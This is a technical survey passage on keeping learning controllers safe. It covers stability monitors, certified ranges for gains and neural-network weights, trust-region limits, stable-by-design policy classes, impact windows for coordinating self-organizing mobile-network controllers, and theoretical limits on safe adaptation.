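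The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Unlike eigenvalues, these factors do give a bound when matrices are multiplied: the product can't stretch a vector by more than the product of the separate factors. A simple test would require every D to have a largest singular value below 1. It would reject both matrices in the example, each of which can stretch a vector about tenfold in a single step, although either is harmless when used alone. Ng and Kim therefore apply the test to N steps at a time:

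1. Start with a stable controller for which N steps shrink every state by at least a fraction ε.
2. When the learner proposes new gains, suppose that the controller adopts them and keeps them.
3. Check every block of N steps that includes the new gains, from the block with one new step and N − 1 past steps to the block with N new steps.
4. Accept the gains only if the matrix product for each block has a largest singular value of at most 1 − ε. Otherwise keep the previous gains.

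The only further information the proof needs about the learner is that its proposed gains are bounded. Accepted gains shrink the effect of each disturbance over every N steps, so bounded disturbances produce a bounded state. If the learner switches slowly enough among a finite library of stable gains, the test accepts all its proposals once N is large enough.

Ng and Kim ran the alternating example with N = 150 and ε = 0.1. The learner proposed a switch at every step, but the monitor allowed one only about every 140 steps, and the state stayed small. The test in effect imposed a dwell time, although none had been specified.

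Their second example was a simulated Boeing 747 whose controller estimated the reliability of two sensors online. The learning algorithm had a subtle bug that let a gradient step make an estimated variance negative, though a variance cannot be negative. A standard design program then returned gains that made the controller ignore all sensor readings, and without the monitor the aircraft entered growing oscillations. The monitor rejected the faulty gains, and the simulated aircraft remained stable. Nobody had to anticipate the bug, because the monitor examined only its effect on the closed loop.

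The guaranteed bound on the state is very loose because it contains a factor of (1 + ψ)^N, where ψ bounds the size of D. For the alternating example, the bound allows a state more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as large as the disturbance, although the simulated state stayed within single digits. The theorem therefore rules out divergence, but safety has to be checked separately.

The monitor also needs to know A and B. If they are uncertain, Ng and Kim suggest requiring the test to pass for every sequence of matrices drawn from a fixed set of possibilities. With k possibilities per step, a block of N steps has k^N sequences, which is too many to check one by one when k = 2 and N = 150. They note that a suitable change of coordinates often allows a very small N, sometimes N = 1. The same approach can cover some nonlinear plants, and in simulations of an autonomous helicopter it stabilised an adaptive controller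 that otherwise caused growing oscillations. For a neural policy, whose gain varies with the state, the set of possible matrices would have to include every local gain the network can produce.

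## How is a safe range for gains or network weights found?

Ng and Kim's monitor tests each set of gains when the learner proposes it. An engineer can also work out a range beforehand in which every setting is acceptable, so that the controller only has to check whether a proposed setting falls within it. For the tank's single gain, a formula gave the range. With two gains, the safe range of one depends on the value of the other. A neural network can have thousands of weights, and no simple formula describes their joint effect on the plant.

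### Two gains that are safe only in combination

Consider a cart on a track whose motor takes about one time unit to build up force. The controller pushes against the cart's position error with gain p and against its speed with gain d. The eigenvalues of the loop are the roots of

s³ + s² + d·s + p = 0,

and all three have negative real parts exactly when p is positive and d is greater than p.

Testing one gain at a time can overstate how far both can safely move together. From a baseline of p = 0.2 and d = 1, p alone can rise by almost 0.8, or d alone can fall by almost 0.8, before the cart becomes unstable. A rule that allows p up to 0.9 and d down to 0.3 keeps each gain within its separate limit, but with both gains at those values, the cart's swings double about every 4.6 time units. If both gains move the wrong way by equal amounts, each must move by less than 0.4 for the cart to stay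 stable.

Separate ranges for p and d are safe only if the lowest permitted d exceeds the highest permitted p, and such ranges always exclude some stable pairs. If both gains must lie between 0 and 1, the stable pairs form a triangle. The largest rectangle inside it, with p below 0.5 and d above 0.5, covers half its area. A joint condition such as d ≥ p + 0.1 keeps 81% of the triangle and still leaves a margin.

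A box leaves out a larger share of the safe combinations as the number of settings grows. If the safe combinations form a ball around the baseline, the largest equal-sided box that fits inside fills 64% of the ball for two settings, 37% for three and about 0.4% for ten. Boxes remain popular because a program can enforce them by clipping each setting separately.

Someone also has to verify that the whole box is safe. For the cart, checking the corner with the highest p and the lowest d is enough. Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that four corner cases are enough for a polynomial of any degree if its coefficients vary independently. Networks have no comparable theorem. Twenty weights give more than a million corners, and the worst combination may lie in the box's interior, so a proof has to cover the whole box at once.

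### Learning inside a box of stable weights

*A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000) developed such a proof for small networks. Robust control designs a fixed controller that is stable for every plant in a specified range, but this makes its response more cautious. Reinforcement learning can adapt to the actual plant but may try unstable controllers while learning. Kretchmar remarks that a learner might crash thousands of helicopters before it found a stable way to control the rotor.

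Kretchmar's solution treats the learner's weight changes as if they were uncertainty about the plant. An engineer who doesn't know a motor's exact strength can assume it lies within 20% of a nominal value and prove stability for every strength in that range. Kretchmar applies the same reasoning to a neural network that works in parallel with a fixed controller.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues limit each weight change to a size of at most β and a speed of at most α, so β acts as a permitted range and α as a step limit. To analyze stability, they replace the network's tanh elements and changing weights with integral quadratic constraints. The analysis proves dynamic stability if it includes the weight changes, and otherwise only static stability.

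Learning then alternates with analysis:

1. Start with weights that give a stable loop and compute a box around them in which stability is guaranteed.
2. Let reinforcement learning adjust the weights inside the box.
3. When the weights reach the edge, pause and compute a new box around their current values.
4. Resume learning in the new box.

No certified box can contain unstable weights, so the learner has to go around an unstable region that it might otherwise cross.

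Suppose a network with two weights, W and V, controls the tank's pump by u = −V · tanh(W · y), where y is the delayed reading. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the effective gain never exceeds W · V. By the nonlinear form of the 3/2 theorem, the loop is stable if W · V stays below 1.5 and neither weight falls to zero. Starting from W = 1 and V = 0.5, each weight may move by just under 0.5 in either direction, because the product then stays below 1.5 × 1. The pair W = 0.9 and V = 1.4 is also stable, with a product of 1.26, but it lies outside this range. Learning can still reach it in two stages if the weights first move close to W = 0.5 and V = 1, where the same calculation gives a new range that extends to about W = 1 and V = 1.5.

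Kretchmar applied the method to a simple positioning system, a mass on a spring, a distillation column and a heating system. A distillation column separates liquids by boiling, and its control variables interact in complex ways. A controller designed for the exact model of the column performed well on that model but very badly when the simulated plant differed from it. Anderson and colleagues report a sum of squared errors of 0.646 for this controller, 0.286 for a robust controller and 0.243 for the robust controller with learning. Most of the improvement came from robust design, and learning removed 15% of the remaining error. Learning without the stability bounds reached the same final performance but went through periods of instability, which a test of the finished policy would not have detected.

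Kretchmar also analyzed stability with a second tool, µ-analysis. The standard test assumes that each uncertain element is linear and constant over time. Neither a tanh element nor a weight in training meets this assumption, so passing the standard test alone would not prove dynamic stability. Jin and Lavaei (2018) object in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* that computing a new safe region at each iteration quickly becomes intractable as the network grows.

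### A box from a list of forbidden actions

Anisimov and colleagues also confine the weights to a box, but they need no full model of the plant. They start from a list of actions that the policy must never choose. Their method prepares a policy for a new task while keeping it safe on the original one:

1. The engineer writes a program that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. In Frozen Lake, this means any move that could end in a hole.
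2. For every state with at least one unsafe action, the program lists the safe ones.
3. The researchers train a policy on the original task until it passes a safety test in all these states.
4. An optimisation program finds the largest box of weights, centred on this policy, in which every policy passes the test.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning adapts the policy to the new task, and the program clips every weight to its interval after each update.

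The policy gives each action a probability and, once deployed, always takes the most probable one. The most probable action can switch abruptly as the weights change, which makes it hard to optimise directly. Anisimov and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of the safe actions and require the total to exceed M/(M + 1) in a state with M safe actions. The safe actions then have an average probability above 1/(M + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe.

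The test is stricter than necessary. A safe action with a probability of 0.25 is more likely than any of four unsafe ones with 0.1875 each, but it falls short of the required 0.5. The threshold is still needed, because raising the total probability of the safe actions can make the policy worse. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the most likely.

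The program covers a whole box of weights by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. In the tank's two-weight network, suppose W lies between 0.9 and 1.1, V lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the reading y is 2 cm. Then W · y lies between 1.8 and 2.2, its tanh between 0.947 and 0.976, and the size of the action between 0.38 and 0.59. These bounds are guaranteed to hold for every combination of the two weights in the box.

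The bounds become loose when several outputs depend on the same quantity. Suppose one action has the score h + 0.5 and another the score h, where h can be anything from 1 to 2. The first action always scores higher, but the two intervals, 1.5 to 2.5 and 1 to 2, overlap, so the calculation can't prove it. This looseness builds up from layer to layer and shrinks the certified box. To make the box as large as possible, the optimisation maximises the product of the interval widths. It also gives each weight its own width, so a weight with little influence on safety can have a wide interval.

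In Frozen Lake, only clipping kept every episode on the original layout safe. In the second game, where an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, all the methods had only safe episodes. But the unrestrained and penalised policies preferred an unsafe action in about 7% of the states that offered one, and the test episodes didn't visit those states. Safe episodes alone are therefore weak evidence, since a different starting position might have exposed the fault.

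On larger lakes, the restriction reduced performance somewhat. On an 8×8 layout, the clipped policies reached the new goal in 88% of runs, while the others reached it in every run. The theorem guarantees only safety, so the box may contain no policy that performs either task well. In the apple game, the clipped policies stayed safe on the original task, but their average reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestrained learning.

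The guarantee requires a finite list of states, which excludes most physical plants unless someone divides their states into cells. It also requires the policy always to take its preferred action, so it doesn't cover the random actions a learner takes to explore. It applies only to the original task, so a clipped policy can still fall into a hole on the new layout. Labels based on a single step ahead are also less useful for a plant with momentum. For the balanced stick, the engineer would have to forbid every action that takes the lean past the point where the controller can still recover, and finding that point requires a model of the plant. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a safety filter that checks several steps ahead.

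### Limits based on test runs

Cao and colleagues run each candidate policy on a set of test scenarios instead of analysing the network, and compute safety scores g, which must not be positive. The difficulty is predicting, from runs with the current weights θ, how far the weights can move before a score turns positive.

Their answer is a smoothness bound. They assume that for every weight change Δ up to a maximum length,

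g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + (ℓ/2)|Δ|²,

where the gradient ∇g is the score's slope in each direction and the constant ℓ limits how quickly that slope can change. If the right-hand side is at most zero, the new weights are safe.

The tank's single gain can stand in for the weights. Let the score be how far the level falls below its target after the 8 cm surge, in centimetres, minus the permitted 5. At k = 0.6 the level falls 0.9 cm below the target, so the score is about −4.1, and it rises by 6.8 per unit of gain. A straight line with this slope reaches zero at k = 1.2, but the level actually falls 5.6 cm there, which is over the limit, because the slope increases with the gain. With ℓ = 10, which is large enough for this range, the bound allows an increase to k = 1.05, where the level falls 4.4 cm. Applying the bound again from there allows k = 1.12. By this induction from one safe policy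 to the next, every accepted gain is safe, and the steps shorten as the gain approaches the true limit of 1.125.

Simulators don't usually provide the gradient of a safety score, so Cao and colleagues estimate the gradient's effect from the measured scores of recent trial updates. They look for the combination of these updates that comes closest to the ordinary gradient step and still satisfies the bound, with an allowance for estimation error. The computation depends on the number of trials and scores but not on the number of weights, so the method can handle large networks. Cao and colleagues say the method is conservative mainly because it can only combine directions it has already tried.

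The method's weak point is the constant ℓ. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural policy, so the method estimates it from the steepest changes among the sampled updates. In the tank, an estimate of 1 instead of 10 would allow k = 1.18, where the level falls 5.4 cm. As a safeguard, the algorithm runs each corrected policy on the scenarios before accepting it. If a score is positive, it increases ℓ and tries again, so acceptance depends more on the test run than on the bound. The algorithm also runs every uncorrected gradient step to measure its scores, and such a step may be unsafe. These tests should therefore be run in a simulator, and the guarantee depends on that simulator's accuracy.

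Cao and colleagues report two small experiments. In the first, a network had to imitate a curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although the curve itself exceeds these limits. The network followed the curve within the limits and levelled off at them, whereas a soft penalty let it exceed them. The limits were enforced at 64 points, so they are not guaranteed to hold between those points. In the second, a policy learned to control a simulated object's position and speed by imitating a deliberately harmful expert. The policy started as an exact copy of a safe controller, because the added network's last layer was set to zero. It moved towards the expert's behaviour but still brought the object to rest from the states that the safe controller could handle, whereas the expert failed from a substantial share of them.

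### Searching a few gains by experiment

If the controller has only a few gains, engineers can search for good values in trials on the real plant. Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt for such problems in 2015. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an error band for every untried setting. SafeOpt tries a setting only if the pessimistic end of its band is safe. Each trial narrows the bands for similar settings, so the set of settings known to be safe grows outwards from the baseline. This set can take any shape, including the triangle of stable gains for the cart.

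The method depends on assumptions about how quickly the score can change. In the tank at k = 0.5, the level falls 0.3 cm below its target, which leaves 4.7 cm before the limit. If this drop increases by at most 10 cm per unit of gain, every gain up to 0.97 is safe. A trial at 0.97 gives a drop of 3.8 cm and extends the safe range to 1.09, and further trials approach the true limit. But the slope at k = 0.5 is only 4 cm per unit of gain, while the true maximum in this range is 8. An engineer who measured the slope at k = 0.5 might assume a maximum of 5 and calculate that a gain of 1.43 is safe, when the level would actually fall 7.5 cm, exceeding the 5 cm limit.

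Christian Fiedler and colleagues criticised SafeOpt on these grounds in 2024. Its proof requires an upper bound on a mathematical norm that measures the complexity of the unknown score function, and engineers can rarely determine such a bound. Many implementations also replace the error bands' prescribed width with a convenient constant, which invalidates the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues proposed a variant that needs only limits on the slope and the measurement noise. Engineers can relate these limits to a physical plant more easily, but the tank example shows that a wrong slope limit is still dangerous.

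The number of trials restricts the method to small problems. With ten candidate values per gain, four gains give 10,000 combinations. SafeOpt doesn't have to try them all, but a similar search over thousands of weights would need far too many trials to be practical.

### Limiting the policy's slope

Weights affect the plant only through the policy's behaviour. In the tank's two-weight network, W = 0.1 and V = 10 lie far outside the boxes computed earlier, but they give a maximum gain of 1, which is safe. Jin and Lavaei therefore limit the policy's slopes, which are how much each action changes per unit change in each measurement.

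Their theorem applies to a plant whose linear part is stable, by itself or because of an existing controller. The slope limits imply a quadratic inequality between measurements and actions at every moment. If a certain matrix inequality has a solution, the total energy of the plant's motion is at most a fixed multiple of the energy supplied by the learner's random exploration. The policy can change at any speed as long as its slopes stay within the limits, so this certificate needs no step limit. The proof assumes that every policy gives zero action at the same resting point, which a network with adjustable offsets doesn't do automatically.

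Separate upper and lower limits on a policy's slope account for the direction in which the policy acts, which the small-gain theorem ignores. Jin and Lavaei also use the fact that each controller in a decentralised system receives only some of the measurements, so its slope with respect to the measurements it doesn't receive is zero. The table shows the largest slopes they could certify in two simulations.

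| Information in the certificate | Aircraft formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on the overall slope | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the usual sign of each slope | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The signs in the last row come from observations during training. A certificate that uses them holds only while the slopes stay within the assumed range, so the training program has to check or enforce that range. To enforce an overall limit, Jin and Lavaei shrink the weights of all layers by a common factor whenever the network's slope exceeds the certified value. The grid certificate also assumes that the voltage angles of any two generators differ by at most 60°.

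Learning still improved performance considerably within the limits. In typical test runs, it reduced the control cost from the existing controllers' 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft formation, and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. In the grid simulation, policies without a slope limit did slightly better at first than those with one. After about 500 iterations, their performance worsened while their slopes kept growing, until they lost all their earlier improvement and began to destabilise the grid.

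### Why trust regions don't certify safety

The failed grid policies came from a training method based on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which already limits the size of every update. TRPO measures the difference between the old and new policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of action probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The average divergence over the states observed in training must stay below a small limit, such as 0.01.

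An update can keep the average divergence within the limit and still completely reverse the policy's behavior in a rare state. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 equally common states, and in one of them the old policy chooses the safe action 99% of the time. The new policy chooses the unsafe action there 99.99% of the time and is otherwise unchanged. The divergence in that state is about 9.1, but the average over all states is only 0.009, which is within the limit. A controller that acts once per second would take the unsafe action about once every 17 minutes.

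The trust region in TRPO serves a different purpose, which is to keep the new policy close to the old one. TRPO predicts the effect of an update from data collected with the old policy, and the prediction is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly. Its theorem is about improvement in expected reward, which can rise even if the policy causes an accident in a rare state. As Cao and colleagues note, such methods typically don't ensure that each trajectory during training is safe. The reference policy also changes with every update, as it does in PPO.

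Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) adds a limit on the expected total cost, where the designer assigns a cost to undesirable events. It computes each update from a linear approximation of this cost. Joshua Achiam and colleagues, who introduced CPO in 2017, proved that after an update the expected cost can exceed its limit by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the limit on the average divergence, γ is the factor by which the calculation discounts each further step into the future, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can be up to 1,400 · ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy. The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. CPO can still keep costs near their limit in practice, but its theorem can't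 serve as a certificate for a change rule with ordinary values such as these.

### Policies that are stable for every weight value

A stable-by-design policy class, such as the one in *React to Surprises*, removes the need to search for a safe range of weights. The paper uses a control structure known as the Youla parameterisation. A base controller stabilises the plant, a model predicts each measurement, and the learned network responds only to the difference between prediction and measurement, which the paper calls a surprise.

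The heated room needs no base controller because it is already stable. It follows x⁺ = 0.8x + u + w, where w is a disturbance such as an open window. The model predicts 0.8x + u, so the surprise is w. If the policy's action is −q times the latest surprise, its actions affect the room but not later surprises, so there is no feedback loop through the network that could become unstable, however large q is. But a policy that responds to the temperature itself makes the room unstable if its gain exceeds 1.8.

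The network can have a memory as long as it is stable by itself. *React to Surprises* uses recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which are built to be stable for any weights. For example, a one-number memory z that follows z⁺ = tanh(θ) · z + surprise is stable for every weight θ, because tanh(θ) lies strictly between −1 and 1. *React to Surprises* proves that, for linear plants and for nonlinear plants whose full state the controller can measure, this structure includes every controller that achieves the required kind of stability. For these plants, the restriction therefore excludes no good stable policy in principle, whereas a box usually excludes some.

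Model errors weaken the guarantee. If the real room follows x⁺ = 0.9x + u + w but the model still uses 0.8, the surprise becomes 0.1x + w. Because the surprise then depends on the temperature, it creates a feedback loop through the network. The room is stable only for q between −1 and 10. *React to Surprises* restores the guarantee for uncertain models with a small-gain condition on the network, so the designer must again limit how strongly the policy responds.

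A second weakness appears in nonlinear plants with unknown disturbances when the controller can't reconstruct the full state. The paper aims for a strong form of stability in which two runs with the same inputs converge even if they start from different states. In one example, a constant disturbance made two such runs settle into different motions, although every part of the controller met the requirements. The paper proves that the runs still stay within a band whose width depends on the disturbance. An operator who judges a weight change by its effects may therefore see results that depend on the plant's state when the change was made.

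Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, point out that a policy that sees only disturbances may generalise poorly, because even a simple response to the state is hard to express in that form. They split the action into a magnitude and a direction:

u = |M(w) + a(x₀)| · D(x).

M is a stable system that responds to past disturbances, a is a signal that depends on the starting state x₀ and fades over time, and D is any neural network whose output has size at most 1. The direction can depend freely on the current state because it can't make the action larger than the magnitude allows. If the disturbances fade, so does the action, and a plant that is already stable comes to rest.

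With an imperfect model, the gain of M must be less than

1 / [γ(Δ) · (γ(F) + 1)],

where γ(Δ) is the gain of the model error and γ(F) the gain of the plant. For the room with the wrong coefficient, these are 0.1 and 10, so the limit is about 0.91. This is close to the true boundary for a policy that acts in the wrong direction, which becomes unstable at a gain of 1. If the model is completely unknown, the designer must drop M and keep only the fading signal. The policy then needs no model, but its actions die out over time, and only the base controller responds to a disturbance that arrives late.

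Furieri and colleagues tested the structure on two simulated vehicles that had to pass through a narrow corridor and exchange sides. The policies performed about as well as an ordinary neural network, including when the vehicles started from swapped positions that hadn't occurred in training. The proof guarantees that the vehicles come to rest at their targets if disturbances fade. It doesn't rule out collisions on the way, which only reduce the reward.

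## How long should the impact window after a change be?

A certified range limits the values a setting may take, but not how soon it may be changed again. There are three reasons to wait. The plant needs time to settle, the monitor needs enough measurements to judge the result, and other controllers should not act on the same quantities in the meantime. Each reason sets a minimum length for the impact window, measured from the moment of the change, and the window must be at least as long as the longest of these. A dwell time only allows for settling, and a loop can settle quickly yet perform worse than before. The window may also have a maximum length, because a faulty plant can reach its safety limit before the data are conclusive.

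### How many measurements are enough?

Suppose a monitor takes independent readings of a quantity, and the operator knows its mean before the change and its standard deviation σ. The monitor should raise an alarm if the mean has risen by δσ. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm threshold must lie 1.645 of these smaller deviations above the old mean. To catch a real shift 80% of the time, it must also lie 0.842 of them below the new mean. Both conditions hold if

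n ≥ ((1.645 + 0.842) / δ)².

For a shift of half a standard deviation (δ = 0.5), this gives 24.7, so the monitor needs 25 readings. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation needs 99. If the operator has to estimate the old mean from an equally long record, a shift of half a standard deviation needs 50 readings before the change and 50 after it.

Measurements from a physical plant are rarely independent, because a level that is high now will probably still be high a moment later. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is ρ and fades by the same factor with each further step, the required number of readings grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the monitor needs about 220 readings instead of 25. Sampling faster doesn't shorten the window, because readings taken closer together are more strongly correlated. If the correlation fades exponentially with a time constant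 τ, the window needs to last about 50τ however often the monitor reads the sensor.

Suppose random inflows keep the water tank's level fluctuating, and the operator wants to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation in the average level. Readings taken while the loop is still settling would distort the test, so the impact window must cover the settling time plus the time needed to collect enough readings afterward.

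| Gain k | Time to settle to 2% | Time to collect data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | 150 | 161 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 58 | 63 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

At k = 0.25, the level drifts slowly, so almost the whole window is needed to collect data. At k = 1.2, the level fluctuates quickly, so its average becomes clear soon after the loop settles. The tank's window of 20 time units was based only on settling. At k = 0.5, it leaves only 15 time units for data, so the test would detect the shift about 36% of the time instead of 80%.

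### Impact time and impact area in mobile networks

Mobile network operators had to make the waiting period explicit because many automatic controllers adjust the same equipment. In a self-organizing network, separate programs change antenna tilt, transmission power and the rules for handing a moving phone from one cell to the next. One program may make handovers from a cell easier to relieve congestion while another makes them harder to prevent dropped calls.

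3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, describes a coordinator from which such programs may request permission before changing a setting. In ETSI's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2024), the request can include an "impact time", during which nothing else should interfere with the setting, and an "impact area", the other objects that the change may affect. The coordinator can confirm, suspend or reject the request, and it can block other programs from changing the same setting for a specified period. 3GPP's requirements document of the same name gives two changes within the impact time as an example of a conflict. It also has each program check whether the network has improved after a change, and allows a return to the previous configuration if it hasn't. 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for 5G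 networks* (2024) keeps this check and lets the management system give programs the ranges for their settings.

The specifications don't say how to calculate the impact time. Bandh (2013), in *Coordination of autonomic function execution in Self-Organizing Networks*, builds it from four parts:

- Enforcement time lasts until the equipment has adopted the new setting.
- Visibility delay lasts until the measurements reflect it.
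- Protection time lets the next program collect a full set of clean measurements.
- Relevance time keeps the change on record for as long as an operator's rule needs it, for example a rule against repeatedly reversing a setting.

The program that made the change determines the enforcement time and visibility delay, but the protection time depends on the program that would act next. A program that needs a day of data must wait longer than one that needs five minutes. The impact time therefore depends on both programs, so adding a new program requires new values for every existing program it could conflict with.

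Reporting schedules lengthen the wait further. Network equipment typically sends totals for fixed periods of between five minutes and several days. Suppose the period is an hour and a change takes effect ten minutes into it. The first report mixes old and new behaviour, so the first report covering only the new behaviour arrives 110 minutes after the change. A fixed wait of two hours would be safe for any starting time, but it would end ten minutes after that report. A program that asks for permission as soon as the report arrives would be refused and might not ask again for another hour. Bandh avoids this by extending the visibility delay to the end of the current reporting period and starting the protection time there.

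The impact area determines which programs have to wait. If a program retunes one cell, affects that cell's neighbours and uses measurements from the neighbours' neighbours, its impact area includes every cell up to two steps away. Programs whose areas don't overlap can run at the same time. A larger area prevents more conflicts but blocks more changes that would have been useful.

Bandh tested coordination on a simulated network of 32 cells and 1,500 moving users, with a gap in coverage between five of the cells. Three programs adjusted antenna tilt, transmission power and handovers over 30 reporting periods of 90 minutes each. Without coordination, some antennas tilted back and forth. Average throughput around the gap fell by 23% in that case, but rose by 20% when the programs were coordinated. The coordinator blocked changes to a cell for one full reporting period after each change. It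 also reserved the first ten periods for tilt, the next ten for power and the last ten for handovers, an order Bandh chose after studying each program alone. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of waiting from that of the fixed order.

### Observation windows and premature undo requests

An automatic monitor that can reverse changes may do so too early. Many programs search for a good setting by trying several, and performance can dip along the way. In *An Adaptive Observation Window for Verifying Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016), Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa describe how a short observation window leads the monitor to wrongly request a reversal during such a dip. The program then never reaches the better setting that would have followed. A long window lets more changes accumulate, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a lasting fault.

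Their solution is a window whose length depends on how bad the results are. For each cell, the monitor measures how many standard deviations each performance indicator lies from its normal value, with negative numbers for worse performance. It averages these into a score χ and smooths the score over time:

new indicator = α · χ + (1 − α) · old indicator.

The weight α is 0.2 if the score is within one standard deviation of normal, 0.4 if it is between one and two, and 0.8 beyond that. The monitor considers an undo request only when the average indicator in an area falls below −1.75. If a cell's indicator starts at zero and its score stays at −1.9, the indicator takes five rounds to cross that threshold. A single score of −2.5 would take it from zero to −2.0, so the monitor reacts quickly to severe failures while giving moderate ones time to recover.

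The researchers simulated 32 cells and gave nine of them outdated coverage settings. In seven runs of 12 rounds, each round representing 100 minutes, optimisation programs tried to repair the coverage, and a monitor could interrupt them from the third round. Two earlier monitoring methods without smoothing triggered undo requests during temporary dips, and performance in the two most affected areas kept fluctuating below its normal level. The third method, which used a smoothed indicator, gave the best performance.

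The evidence for the method is one-sided, however. After the fourth round, the indicator never crossed its threshold in the areas shown, so the monitor didn't intervene. The results from then on might have been just as good without it. The study presents its results as graphs, gives no count of false undo requests, and doesn't measure how quickly the smoothed indicator detects a change that does lasting harm.

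### Conflicts that waiting cannot resolve

An impact window can prevent two controllers from acting at the same time, but it can't make their aims compatible. Nokia's *pCR 28.867 Revise terminology on CCL conflicts* (2024), a proposal for a 3GPP study of closed control loops, distinguishes five kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | One loop wants a station's load above 90%, another wants it below 90% |
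| Direct actions | One loop adds computing resources to a station, another removes them to save energy |
| Indirect effects | One loop lowers an antenna to reduce interference and disturbs another loop's handovers |
| Timing | Two loops schedule opposite changes for 04:00 |
| Scope | One loop switches off a cell whose load another loop is measuring |

Better timing resolves the 04:00 conflict only temporarily. Nokia notes that loops with contradictory actions may push a value back and forth indefinitely, even if they take turns. With a one-day window, the station would gain resources one day and lose them the next.

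The proposal therefore adds a coordinator that compares the loops' goals and can revise them. Operators can give each loop a priority from 1 to 10. If two conflicting loops have equal priority, the one that misses its target by the larger percentage goes first. For example, a loop with a target of 200 megabits per second that delivers only 100 misses by 50%, so it goes before a loop that misses by 20%. The loops still carry out their own decisions, which avoids concentrating all control in the coordinator.

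Learned controllers make this coordination harder. An engineer can work out which measurements a fixed program affects and set its impact area in advance, but a policy in training may start to use an action it had not used before. In open radio networks, where applications from different suppliers can control the same base stations, a supplier may not know what the other applications do. The coordinator then has to look for conflicts in the measurements as well as in a list prepared beforehand. ETSI lists missed targets and oscillating settings among the signs of conflict.

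### When the plant can't wait for the data

So far we have assumed that the operator can extend the window until the data are conclusive. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves that this is not always possible, because a test that reveals the plant's condition may also use up its headroom, the distance left to a safety limit.

In this example, a device earns more reward the harder it runs. In each round the controller chooses a command u, and the device's thermal headroom shrinks by θu², where θ measures wear. A sensor reads θu plus noise with standard deviation σ. A healthy device has θ = 0 and could run at full power indefinitely. A worn device has θ = w and starts with headroom d. Until the controller can rule out wear, it must keep the sum of all u² below d/w.

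Each reading adds w²u²/(2σ²) to the evidence that separates the two cases. Evidence here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings expected from a healthy device and those expected from a worn one. Since the sum of u² can't exceed d/w, the total evidence is at most

w · d / (2σ²),

however long the controller waits. Gentler tests don't help, because halving u makes the headroom last four times as long but cuts the evidence per reading to a quarter.

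Suppose the controller's probability of causing a violation over T rounds must be at most 1/T². It then needs evidence of about 2 ln T before it can reliably run a healthy device at full power. For 1,000 rounds, that is about 13.8, but with w = 1, σ = 1 and d = 2, the controller can collect only 1.

Saligrama's main theorem turns this shortage into a loss of performance. It defines commitment as the first action after which the controller could no longer stay safe if the device were worn. Let I be the most evidence a safe policy can collect before commitment, α the highest probability with which it may commit on a worn device, and G the extra reward on a healthy device that only commitment makes available. Compared with a controller that knows the device is healthy, every safe policy loses at least

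G · (½e^(−I) − α) − ζ,

where ζ is a correction for rare unsafe runs. With I = 1 and negligible α and ζ, the loss is at least 18% of G. In this example G grows in proportion to T, so a longer operating life doesn't reduce the average loss per round to zero.

The proof compares the error of holding back on a healthy device with the error of committing on a worn one. If the readings before commitment look similar in both cases, no rule can make both errors rare, and their probabilities add up to at least ½e^(−I). Safety requires the probability of committing on a worn device to be close to zero, so the policy must often hold back on a healthy one. The reading that follows the committing action arrives too late to improve the decision.

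A designer can avoid the limit by changing the plant or its sensors. If the device regains 0.1 units of headroom per round, the available evidence grows steadily and reaches 13.8 after about 260 rounds. Adding a sensor that measures the remaining headroom directly also helps. After a test that would use one unit of headroom on a worn device, a worn device permanently has one unit less than a sound one. The controller can then stop the device and keep reading the sensor, and fewer than 30 further readings are enough to tell the two cases apart.

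### Searching for a fault against a deadline

In another of Saligrama's models, the safe time is a fixed number of rounds. One of eight components has a fault, and its state moves one step towards a safety limit each round. If the limit is N steps away, the controller has N rounds to find the fault. It can inspect one component per round, and the reading averages 2.5 at the faulty component and 0 elsewhere, with a noise level of 1.

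The controller removes a component from its list of suspects when the readings are a million times more likely if that component is healthy than if it is faulty. At the deadline, it divides its countermeasures equally among the remaining suspects. It must also divide its output by the number of suspects, so with three suspects it can produce only a third of its full output. Removing the faulty component from the list by mistake causes a violation in the next round.

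With 36 safe rounds in an operation of 1,000 rounds, simulations gave these results:

| Controller | Average output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Keeps all eight suspects | 15.7% |
| Shortens the list safely | 38.9% |
| Knows the faulty component | 100% |

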